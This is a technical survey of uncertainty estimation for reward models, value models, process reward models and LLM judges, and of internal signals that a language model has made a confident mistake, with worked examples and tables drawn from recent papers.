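A user usually reads a correctness head's score once. Reward models and value models are put to a more demanding use, because another system searches many answers for the one with the highest score, and that search favours answers whose scores are too high. Several research groups have added an uncertainty output to these models to counter this.

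### Why searching for high scores misleads

A reward model takes a question and an answer as input and returns a number, the reward. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers for which people have chosen the better one. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88%.

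A value model estimates the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from an unfinished solution, whereas a process reward model (PRM) typically estimates whether the steps so far are correct.

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers, of which 90 resemble the reward model's training data and 10 don't. The reward errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the familiar answers and 2 on the unfamiliar ones. The answer with the highest reward will be one of the 10 unfamiliar ones about 95% of the time, and its reward will be about 3 too high on average. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many rounds, because it makes highly rewarded answers more common while the reward model's training data stay the same.

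### A mean and a variance for human ratings

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan et al., 2024) adds a variance head to existing reward models with eight billion parameters. The head outputs the mean and variance of the rating an answer would get on each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. The sum of the variances is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which arises because people disagree about what makes a good answer.

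One of the two losses used to train the head is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is lowest when the predicted variance equals the variance of the ratings plus the squared error of the predicted mean. A high predicted variance can therefore mean that raters disagree or that the model predicts their ratings badly. Raters have less reason to disagree about a puzzle with a definite solution, so more of the predicted variance may come from the model's error.

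The other loss draws a random score from the predicted distribution and squares its distance from the actual rating. On average this equals

(mean − rating)² + variance

so training pushes the variance towards zero on every example, whatever the rating. Lou and colleagues derive this effect and suggest that the remaining variance indicates how familiar an input is. That is plausible, since training shrinks the variance most on inputs like the training data. But it makes the output a novelty score.

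The second loss nevertheless gave better rankings on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers, where the reward model preferred the better answer 92.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the first loss. Lou and colleagues used the first loss for their uncertainty experiments because it models the ratings better. A high benchmark score is therefore not evidence that a reward model's variance is meaningful.

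To measure epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models and took the largest difference between any two models' rewards. All three start from the same pretrained reward model, so they may share its mistakes. A second measure is the largest variance that any of the three predicts. It is meant to cover both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but it can be low even when the models' rewards are far apart.

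Lou and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs, using multiplications of large random numbers. Both the predicted variance and the disagreement were much higher on these than on training examples, which shows that the models detect unusual inputs. However, the three multiplications they list all have correct answers (for example, 233 × 6,124 = 1,426,892), so a user who rejected high-variance answers would have rejected three correct ones.

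They also measured how often the models preferred the better answer on 2,000 held-out prompts. Accuracy rose when they excluded answers with high uncertainty. This is direct evidence that rewards are more reliable when uncertainty is low. However, the test used only familiar data and measured ranking rather than calibration.

Lou and colleagues also used uncertainty when training language models with these rewards. After reinforcement learning without an uncertainty penalty, the model beat its starting version in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Penalising answers above an uncertainty threshold raised this rate at all three thresholds they tried. The comparisons used general instructions, so they don't show whether the penalty improves reasoning.

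### Subtracting the variance from the reward

A system can also use the variance directly to choose an answer, by subtracting k times the variance from the reward. The table applies this rule with k = 1 to three invented cases of the City A puzzle, where "east" is correct.

| Case | Rewards (east, west) | Variances (east, west) | Penalised rewards (east, west) | Choice without penalty | Choice with penalty |
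|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 1.4 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.80 | West | East |
| 2 | 1.0, 1.4 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.90, 1.35 | West | West |
| 3 | 1.2, 1.0 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.95 | East | West |

In case 1, the wrong answer has a high reward but also a high variance, so the penalty corrects the choice. In case 2, the wrong answer has a low variance, so the penalty increases the gap between its score and the correct answer's. In case 3, the reward alone would have picked the correct answer, but the penalty changes the choice because the correct answer is unfamiliar. City A could easily produce case 2 or 3, since "west" fits the familiar association with Chile.

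The choice also depends on k. In case 1, the penalty changes the answer only if k is above 0.8. With a very large k, the rule picks the answer with the lowest variance, whatever its reward, as the Deliberative Reasoning Network does. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variances by 100, so a k that suited the old scale will penalise uncertainty too heavily on the new one. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem, and *RewardUQ* (2026) does this to compute a lower bound on the reward.

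### A broader comparison of reward models

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty in reward models: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters (small sets of added weights), dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. It trains the models on three collections of human or AI preferences and tests them on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. ECE was typically below 0.10, which is fairly good for a benchmark from a different source than the training data. But smaller models achieved this partly by predicting probabilities close to 50%, which are of little use for choosing an answer, and larger models tended to be overconfident. The scores are also averaged over all categories, so they don't show how well the methods are calibrated on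 reasoning.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, on a measure that rewards confident correct choices and penalises confident errors. Its uncertainty for an answer with features z is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ d dᵀ + λI

where d is the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer in a training pair. Like the variance of the kernel heads, u doesn't depend on the labels, because reversing a preference changes the sign of d but leaves d dᵀ the same. This head can still do well on the benchmark because the measure counts a choice as confident if the gap between the rewards is large compared with their uncertainties, and the rewards do depend on the labels.

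*RewardUQ* classes variance heads like that of Lou and colleagues as estimates of aleatoric uncertainty and doesn't test them, because the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for random preferences. Adding noise to the rewards only moves the predicted preference closer to 50%. For instance, a reward difference of 2 with a noise variance of 4 gives a predicted preference of about 78%, the same as a difference of 1.25 without noise. Repeated choices between the same two answers couldn't distinguish these cases. Training on ratings, as Lou and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

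### Value models that keep uncertain candidates

*Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) gives partial solutions an extra chance when their value estimates are uncertain, instead of penalizing them. In its search, a language model extends several partial solutions by one step, a value model scores the results, and the system keeps the few with the highest scores. If the value model scores an unfamiliar but correct path too low, the search loses that path permanently.

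Their head computes the value of a partial solution as

v = xb + x(W + W₀)ζ

Here x is the hidden state, xb is the mean estimate and ζ is a list of ten random numbers. The weights in W₀ are random and fixed, and training adjusts W to cancel them on familiar inputs. The value therefore hardly changes with ζ on those inputs, but it varies on unfamiliar ones, where W and W₀ don't cancel.

The training loss compares the correctness label with ten pairs of predictions, and the two predictions in each pair lie equally far above and below the mean. Suppose the mean is 0.6 and one pair is 0.8 and 0.4. The pair's average squared error is 0.20 if the label is 1 and 0.40 if the label is 0. The spread contributes 0.04 in both cases, and the mean contributes the remaining 0.16 or 0.36. Because the label changes only the mean's contribution, it affects the spread only indirectly, through the hidden states.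 The spread therefore measures novelty, as it does with Lou and colleagues' second loss.

The system chooses candidates by drawing ζ, keeping the candidate with the highest resulting value, and repeating until it has enough. Suppose one candidate has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If their values vary independently, the second has the higher value in about 40% of draws. Ranking by mean would always favor the first, and a penalty for uncertainty would increase the gap between them.

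Yu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. They measured how often at least one of the final solutions was correct, which they call coverage. (It is unrelated to coverage in the sense of how often a system answers.)

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent solutions, no search | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with an ordinary value model | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
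| Search with the uncertainty-aware model | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

The uncertainty-aware model has higher coverage than the ordinary one with 8 and 16 solutions, but with 16 it only matches independent sampling. With a single solution, where coverage equals accuracy, it scores 7.6 points lower than the ordinary model. With more solutions, a system still has to pick out a correct one, so higher coverage doesn't guarantee higher final accuracy.

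*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found that ordinary search declines. On both GSM8K and MATH, search with value models or PRMs starts ahead of independent sampling but falls behind as the number of solutions grows.

The coverage figures come from GSM8K's standard test set, so they measure performance on familiar problems, although the search can produce unfamiliar solutions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty is ineffective for the harder MATH problems because the value model performs poorly on them. They add that a prediction with low uncertainty can still be wrong.

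### Calibrating process reward models

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured PRM calibration directly. They interpreted a PRM's score as the probability that a particular language model would reach the right answer from a partial solution. To estimate the true probability, they had the model complete each partial solution many times and calculated the fraction of correct answers.

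They found that PRMs often overestimate this probability, especially for weak language models and hard problems. To correct this, they replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If the head is well calibrated, the true rate is below the predicted 10th percentile in 10% of cases. Unlike the second-order predictors that learn from single outcomes, this head learns from estimated probabilities. The data therefore determine how wide its spread should be, but only for partial solutions like those in the training set.

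Park and colleagues trained the new layer on solutions to 500 MATH problems and tested it on other MATH problems and on AIME, which is much harder. The table gives calibration errors before and after this training, using the 50th percentile as the prediction. The last column weights all bins equally instead of by size.

| Language model | Accuracy on AIME | ECE, MATH | ECE, AIME | Equal weights, AIME |
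|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.49 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.09 | 0.39 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 8.9% | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.39 → 0.28 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 7.8% | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 14.1% | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.07 | 0.37 → 0.13 |

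The improvement on AIME is large and required no AIME labels. The new layer evidently lowers its estimates in response to the greater difficulty of these problems. Temperature scaling and other simple recalibration methods typically failed on AIME because they apply the same correction to every problem with a given score.

But a constant score can also have a low ECE. Always predicting failure would give Llama 3.1 8B an ECE of about 0.03, which is better than the 0.08 in the table. The last column is more useful for deciding which answers to trust. For four of the six models, the average error per bin is still between 0.16 and 0.40 after calibration, which suggests that the few high scores on AIME remain unreliable.

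Calibration doesn't improve the choice among candidates by itself, since, as Park and colleagues note, that depends only on their order. Its benefit is in deciding how many solutions to generate. If each solution is correct with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one correct solution is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

At C = 0.99, a PRM score of 0.9 means sampling two solutions. If the true probability is 0.1, the model needs 44, and two solutions contain a correct one only 19% of the time.

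On MATH, using the calibrated 10th percentile for p reduced the number of solutions from the usual 64 to between 23% and 64% of that number, depending on the language model. Accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 points lower than with all 64 solutions. The uncalibrated PRM was so overconfident that the system generated only about one solution per problem and was no more accurate than a single attempt. These results show that calibration can save computation, but not that it raises accuracy.

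Another response is to rely less on the PRM. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* that PRMs may choose worse answers on unfamiliar or especially hard problems. One of their methods takes a majority vote and uses the PRM only if no answer gets at least half the votes.

### Uncertainty about a judge's verdict

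A language model can also act as the PRM by writing a critique of each step and then a verdict. Ye, Melo and colleagues tested whether such a judge's uncertainty predicts its mistakes in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025). They used Qwen2-Math-72B to judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K, including 129 that human annotators had marked as wrong. For each step, they sampled ten critiques with verdicts, averaged the probabilities of "error" and "no error", and computed the entropy of the averages, which is highest when the two are equally likely.

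This entropy separated the judge's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.680. A simpler entropy, computed from the probabilities of all the words in the critiques, scored 0.408, which is worse than chance. The judge can word the same verdict in many ways, so uncertainty about wording is a poor guide to whether the verdict is correct.

Low entropy here means that the judge's verdict on a step is probably right, whether that verdict is "error" or "no error". The verdicts were 77% accurate overall, less than the 89% that answering "no error" every time would have scored, though unlike that baseline, the judge did find some of the errors.

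Ye and colleagues also split the entropy into a part they call epistemic, which measures how much the verdict changes from one critique to another, and an aleatoric part, which is the average uncertainty that remains after each critique. The epistemic part identified the judge's mistakes almost as well as the total entropy and better than the aleatoric part. They conclude that most of the mistakes they could identify come from a lack of knowledge rather than from noisy labels. However, all ten critiques come from the same model, so if it makes the same mistake with full confidence every time, both parts are zero.

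## Uncertainty and error inside language models

A language model that repeats a mistake with full confidence may still show internal signs of the mistake. Several studies look for these signs in existing models without training a variance head. They also test an assumption behind variance heads, that low epistemic uncertainty accompanies correct reasoning.

### Measuring uncertainty along a reasoning trace

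Grünefeld and colleagues measured uncertainty at every token of the reasoning that five models wrote for GSM8K and ProntoQA. The models have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen 3 and a distilled DeepSeek R1, had training aimed specifically at long reasoning. The study uses three measures:

- Distributional uncertainty is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token.
- Committal uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token that the model chose.
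- Epistemic uncertainty is how much p would vary if the model's parameters were slightly different.

The researchers count distributional and committal uncertainty as aleatoric. An ensemble could estimate the epistemic part, but training several language models is expensive, so they use the squared length of a gradient instead:

epistemic uncertainty ≈ ‖∇p‖²

The gradient ∇p lists how fast p changes with each parameter. If the parameters vary independently around their trained values, all with the same small variance, then the variance of p is proportional to the squared length of ∇p. This assumption is crude because training constrains some parameters much more tightly than others. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly verify their approximations.

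The formula also has a consequence for confident mistakes. The gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so for a single token

‖∇p‖² = [p(1 − p)]² × ‖∇ log-odds‖²

The first factor, the square of the committal uncertainty, is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at p = 0.99. A wrong token with probability 0.99 therefore gets a very low epistemic score unless its log-odds are unusually sensitive to the parameters.

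### Lower epistemic uncertainty on wrong answers

Grünefeld and colleagues computed each measure for two targets, the next token and the final answer the model gave. For example, if a model writes about Chilean wine before answering "west", the trace-level measures taken during that writing concern the next token, and the answer-level measures concern "west".

In all five models, most of the measures were higher on traces that led to a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 12,032 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The model's output entropy averaged 0.844 nats when it answered correctly and 1.567 when it didn't.

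Unlike the other estimates, answer-level epistemic uncertainty was lower on incorrect traces than on correct ones. Grünefeld and colleagues summarise their results as higher aleatoric and lower epistemic uncertainty on incorrect traces, but trace-level epistemic uncertainty was higher on those traces, as would be expected.

They suggest that a model takes poorly supported steps to a wrong answer, and that this answer is closer to its training data than correct answers tend to be. "West" may be such an answer in the City A puzzle. The wording of the answers may also contribute, because for the models without special reasoning training, the "answer" is the whole last paragraph, and right and wrong paragraphs may differ in length or style.

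### What the shape of the uncertainty predicts

Grünefeld and colleagues summarised each trace as an uncertainty trace profile to predict whether it leads to a correct answer. For each measure and target, the profile contains the averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the trace, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well that line fits. This gives 30 numbers per trace. They trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the traces, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set. The table gives the average AUROC for the full profile and for the five numbers from each epistemic measure alone.

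| Model | GSM8K, full profile | GSM8K, trace epistemic | GSM8K, answer epistemic | ProntoQA, full profile | ProntoQA, trace epistemic | ProntoQA, answer epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
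| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The best result was 0.807, for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, where self-certainty achieved 0.689. On ProntoQA, Qwen 2.5 was near chance and Llama 3.2 reached only 0.55. Answer-level epistemic uncertainty is a weak predictor almost everywhere, even though the classifier could learn that a low value means a wrong answer.

The profile's meaning also varies by model. Most measures fell less during wrong traces than during correct ones, but in the two reasoning models, trace-level epistemic uncertainty fell more steeply during wrong traces. A rule learned from Llama 3.1 could therefore be wrong for DeepSeek R1. The paper is also inconsistent about the shape of the decline. In the abstract, a steeper, less linear decline is associated with correct traces, but in the discussion, a steeper, more linear decline is associated with incorrect ones.

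On GSM8K, the first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801. Part of this signal may come from the problem's difficulty, as with the probes that predict correctness before an answer exists. Single uncertainty spikes are harder to interpret. In one dice problem, Qwen 3 wrongly chose a ratio (200%) over a difference (25%), and its uncertainty rose at that point to about 2.4 times the surrounding average. But the largest spikes in both the correct and incorrect traces came at the opening and at the heading "Final Answer".

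Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that ProntoQA may be closer to out-of-distribution reasoning, because GSM8K is probably in the models' pretraining data. That may be true for the language models, but each classifier was trained and tested on the same benchmark. Training a classifier on GSM8K and then testing it, frozen, on ProntoQA would show whether it transfers. A fixed threshold on epistemic uncertainty couldn't carry over between models, because the gradient-based values aren't comparable across them.

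### Separating uncertainty from error

Uncertainty and error may also depend on different parts of a model. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this with sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, which makes each feature more likely to correspond to a recognisable concept.

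They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on half of the test questions in MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many subjects. An answer counted as confident if the entropy over the four options was in the lowest quarter, and as uncertain if it was in the highest quarter. They left out the answers in between and made two comparisons:

- Uncertain correct answers against confident correct answers, to find features linked to uncertainty.
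- Confident wrong answers against confident correct answers, to find features linked to error.

In Llama, 700 features were significantly more active only in the uncertain group and 255 only in the wrong group. Another 102, which Patel and colleagues call confounded, were significantly more active in both.

They then set features to zero while the model was answering. Suppressing uncertainty features often hurt the model's performance, and in Llama, suppressing a single one lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points. Suppressing error features had almost no effect, with 68% of the 137 tested in Llama leaving accuracy nearly unchanged. Suppressing 55 confounded features that had passed a screening test raised accuracy on the other half of MMLU from 61.9% to 63.0% and lowered average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Suppressing randomly chosen features changed neither figure much.

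The fall in entropy that Patel and colleagues present as an improvement probably makes the model overconfident. If the chosen answer has probability p, the entropy is at least 1.39 × (1 − p). The average entropy was 0.21, so the model gave its chosen answers an average probability of at least 85%, but only 63% of them were right. Choosing features by entropy alone lowered entropy almost as much but cut accuracy by 10.8 points, so lower entropy can come with either slightly better answers or much worse ones.

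The evidence that error features have no effect is weaker than it looks. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 features they identified may be false positives. When they divided confident from uncertain answers at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error features were still classified as error features. They reply that the stricter division isolates the clearest cases, but suppressing false positives would also have no effect.

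### Abstaining with three features

Patel and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on three confounded features from one of Llama's middle layers to predict whether an answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.6, Llama answered 53% of the held-out questions and got 81% of them right, compared with 62% when it answered everything. Offering Llama "I don't know" as a fifth option raised its accuracy only to 64%, with 91% of the questions answered.

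The accuracy at each threshold also allows a rough calibration check. The table groups the 7,021 held-out answers by their estimated probability of being correct.

| Estimated probability | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 728 | 27% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 904 | 36% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 867 | 45% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 813 | 51% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 706 | 59% |
| 0.7 or more | 3,003 | 87% |

The estimates are close to the true shares, which is a good result for three numbers from one layer. However, the regression was trained on correctness labels, so it is a small correctness head, and the held-out questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions. Patel and colleagues report that it also transfers to ARC-Challenge, but that is another multiple-choice test of factual knowledge.

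The internal features had no advantage over the output. They ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for the entropy of the four answer probabilities.

### What hidden states add to the output

In principle, a hidden state should contain at least as much information as the output computed from it. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, build a framework on this idea, with four places where a method can observe uncertainty:

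1. The updates that individual attention heads and feed-forward layers add to the hidden state.
2. The hidden state, which is the sum of these updates.
3. The token probabilities that the model computes from the hidden state.
4. The distribution of meanings among the answers the model could give.

Each of these determines the next, and each step discards information. The sum of the updates doesn't show how much each component contributed, and grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. Whether the discarded information matters depends on what the developer wants to predict.

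Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict correctness from each of the four stages, and each probe also used the information from the later stages. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5, adding token probabilities and hidden states to meanings raised AUROC from 0.871 to 0.908 on TriviaQA, from 0.922 to 0.965 on PopQA (another set of factual questions), and from 0.796 to 0.807 on MMLU. For the other two models, the gains were below 0.02.

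These averages don't show how the results differed for confident errors. When Liang and colleagues removed the less confident answers, the probes became worse at finding the remaining errors, partly because fewer errors were left. But the benefit of hidden states was greatest for confident errors. In their example, a small Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a maths question. This agreement suggested certainty, but the model's hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

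Hidden states can therefore contain evidence of a mistake that is not visible in the output. But the measurements come from factual questions, and the maths question is only one example. Shelmanov and colleagues also found that a head that takes hidden states as input can overfit to the subject matter.

### Whether ensemble disagreement keeps up with error

The other way to look for hidden mistakes is to compare models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a language model's error an ensemble can detect. They start with the loss for predicting the next token. Some of it is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. For a calibrated model, they treat the rest as epistemic uncertainty and divide it exactly:

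members' average reducible loss = spread + ensemble's reducible loss

The spread is how much the loss falls when an ensemble's members pool their predictions, and it is zero when they all agree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread the visible part of the loss. They call the loss that remains after pooling the invisible part, and it includes the mistakes that all members share.

Suppose two models answer the City A puzzle, and the pooled prediction averages their log probabilities. The correct answer is certain, so the irreducible loss is zero.

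| Probabilities of "east" | Average loss | Spread (visible) | Remaining loss (invisible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.52 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 0.22 and 0.22 | 1.51 | 0 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

The first two pairs have almost the same average loss, but the spread is above zero only in the pair whose models disagree, so it misses the loss in the other pair. The loss is largest when both models are confident in "west", and the spread is still zero.

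Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread in 72 comparisons of public models and in a family of small models they trained themselves. Spread shrank slowly as models grew, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size thus reduces spread by 17% to 37%. The same increase reduced the error that ensembles cannot detect by 32% to 53%, so ensembles detect a growing share of the total error as models grow.

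The visible share is still small. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, it is between 13% and 33%, depending on the model family. Its growth with model size depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody knows exactly. If that loss were zero, the share would shrink with size in all four public families in the sensitivity analysis.

For individual predictions, spread tracks reducible error to some extent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that error by comparing each model with a stronger reference model. The table gives the share of variation in the estimated error (R²) that each score explained for the largest model they tested in each family. A negative R² means the score predicted the error worse than always guessing the average would.

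| Family | Ensemble spread | Entropy of one model | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

Spread did best in these four families, although entropy did better for the small models the researchers trained. The probe resembles a variance head, so its failure is discouraging, but it trained on only 1,152 examples. The reference models are also a weakness. Qwen's reference came from the same family, so mistakes common to the whole family didn't count as errors. Next-token loss also isn't the same as whether an answer is correct.

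Disagreement between quite different models may reveal more. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher on the wrong ones. This differs from Grünefeld and colleagues' answer-level result, perhaps because a gradient measures how sensitive one model is to its own parameters, whereas another model may not share the mistake. The 2026 finding pools several datasets, so some of the difference in disagreement between right and wrong answers may reflect which datasets are hard.

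Ensembles that take less compute to train lose most of this advantage. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately. By their fitted formula, models that separate halfway through have about 63% less spread than fully independent ones, and models that share 90% of their training have about 82% less. Ensembles of small adapters added to one late checkpoint had only a quarter to half the spread of fully trained branches from the same checkpoint.

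### What a head reading the same states could learn

Mistakes that a model makes consistently are hard for most detectors to catch. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested four main types of error detector on these mistakes and found that all four performed much worse, including those that don't rely on agreement between samples.

How well a variance head tracks correctness depends largely on its training target. A head trained to predict an ensemble's spread misses mistakes that the ensemble's members share, just as the ensemble does. The answer-level gradient measure tended to be lower for wrong answers, so a head trained to reproduce it could steer users toward wrong answers if they treat low values as safe. Training several heads on one frozen language model wouldn't solve the problem either. Their estimates might differ, but they would all rely on the same hidden states, from a model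 with the same learned errors.

A correctness head has a better chance of catching confident mistakes if its training data includes them. A developer could measure how well it catches them by collecting unfamiliar problems on which all of the model's sampled answers agree, and computing the head's AUROC on those problems alone. Agreement between samples can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on these problems, so a score well above 0.5 would show that the head's output contains information about correctness that agreement doesn't.
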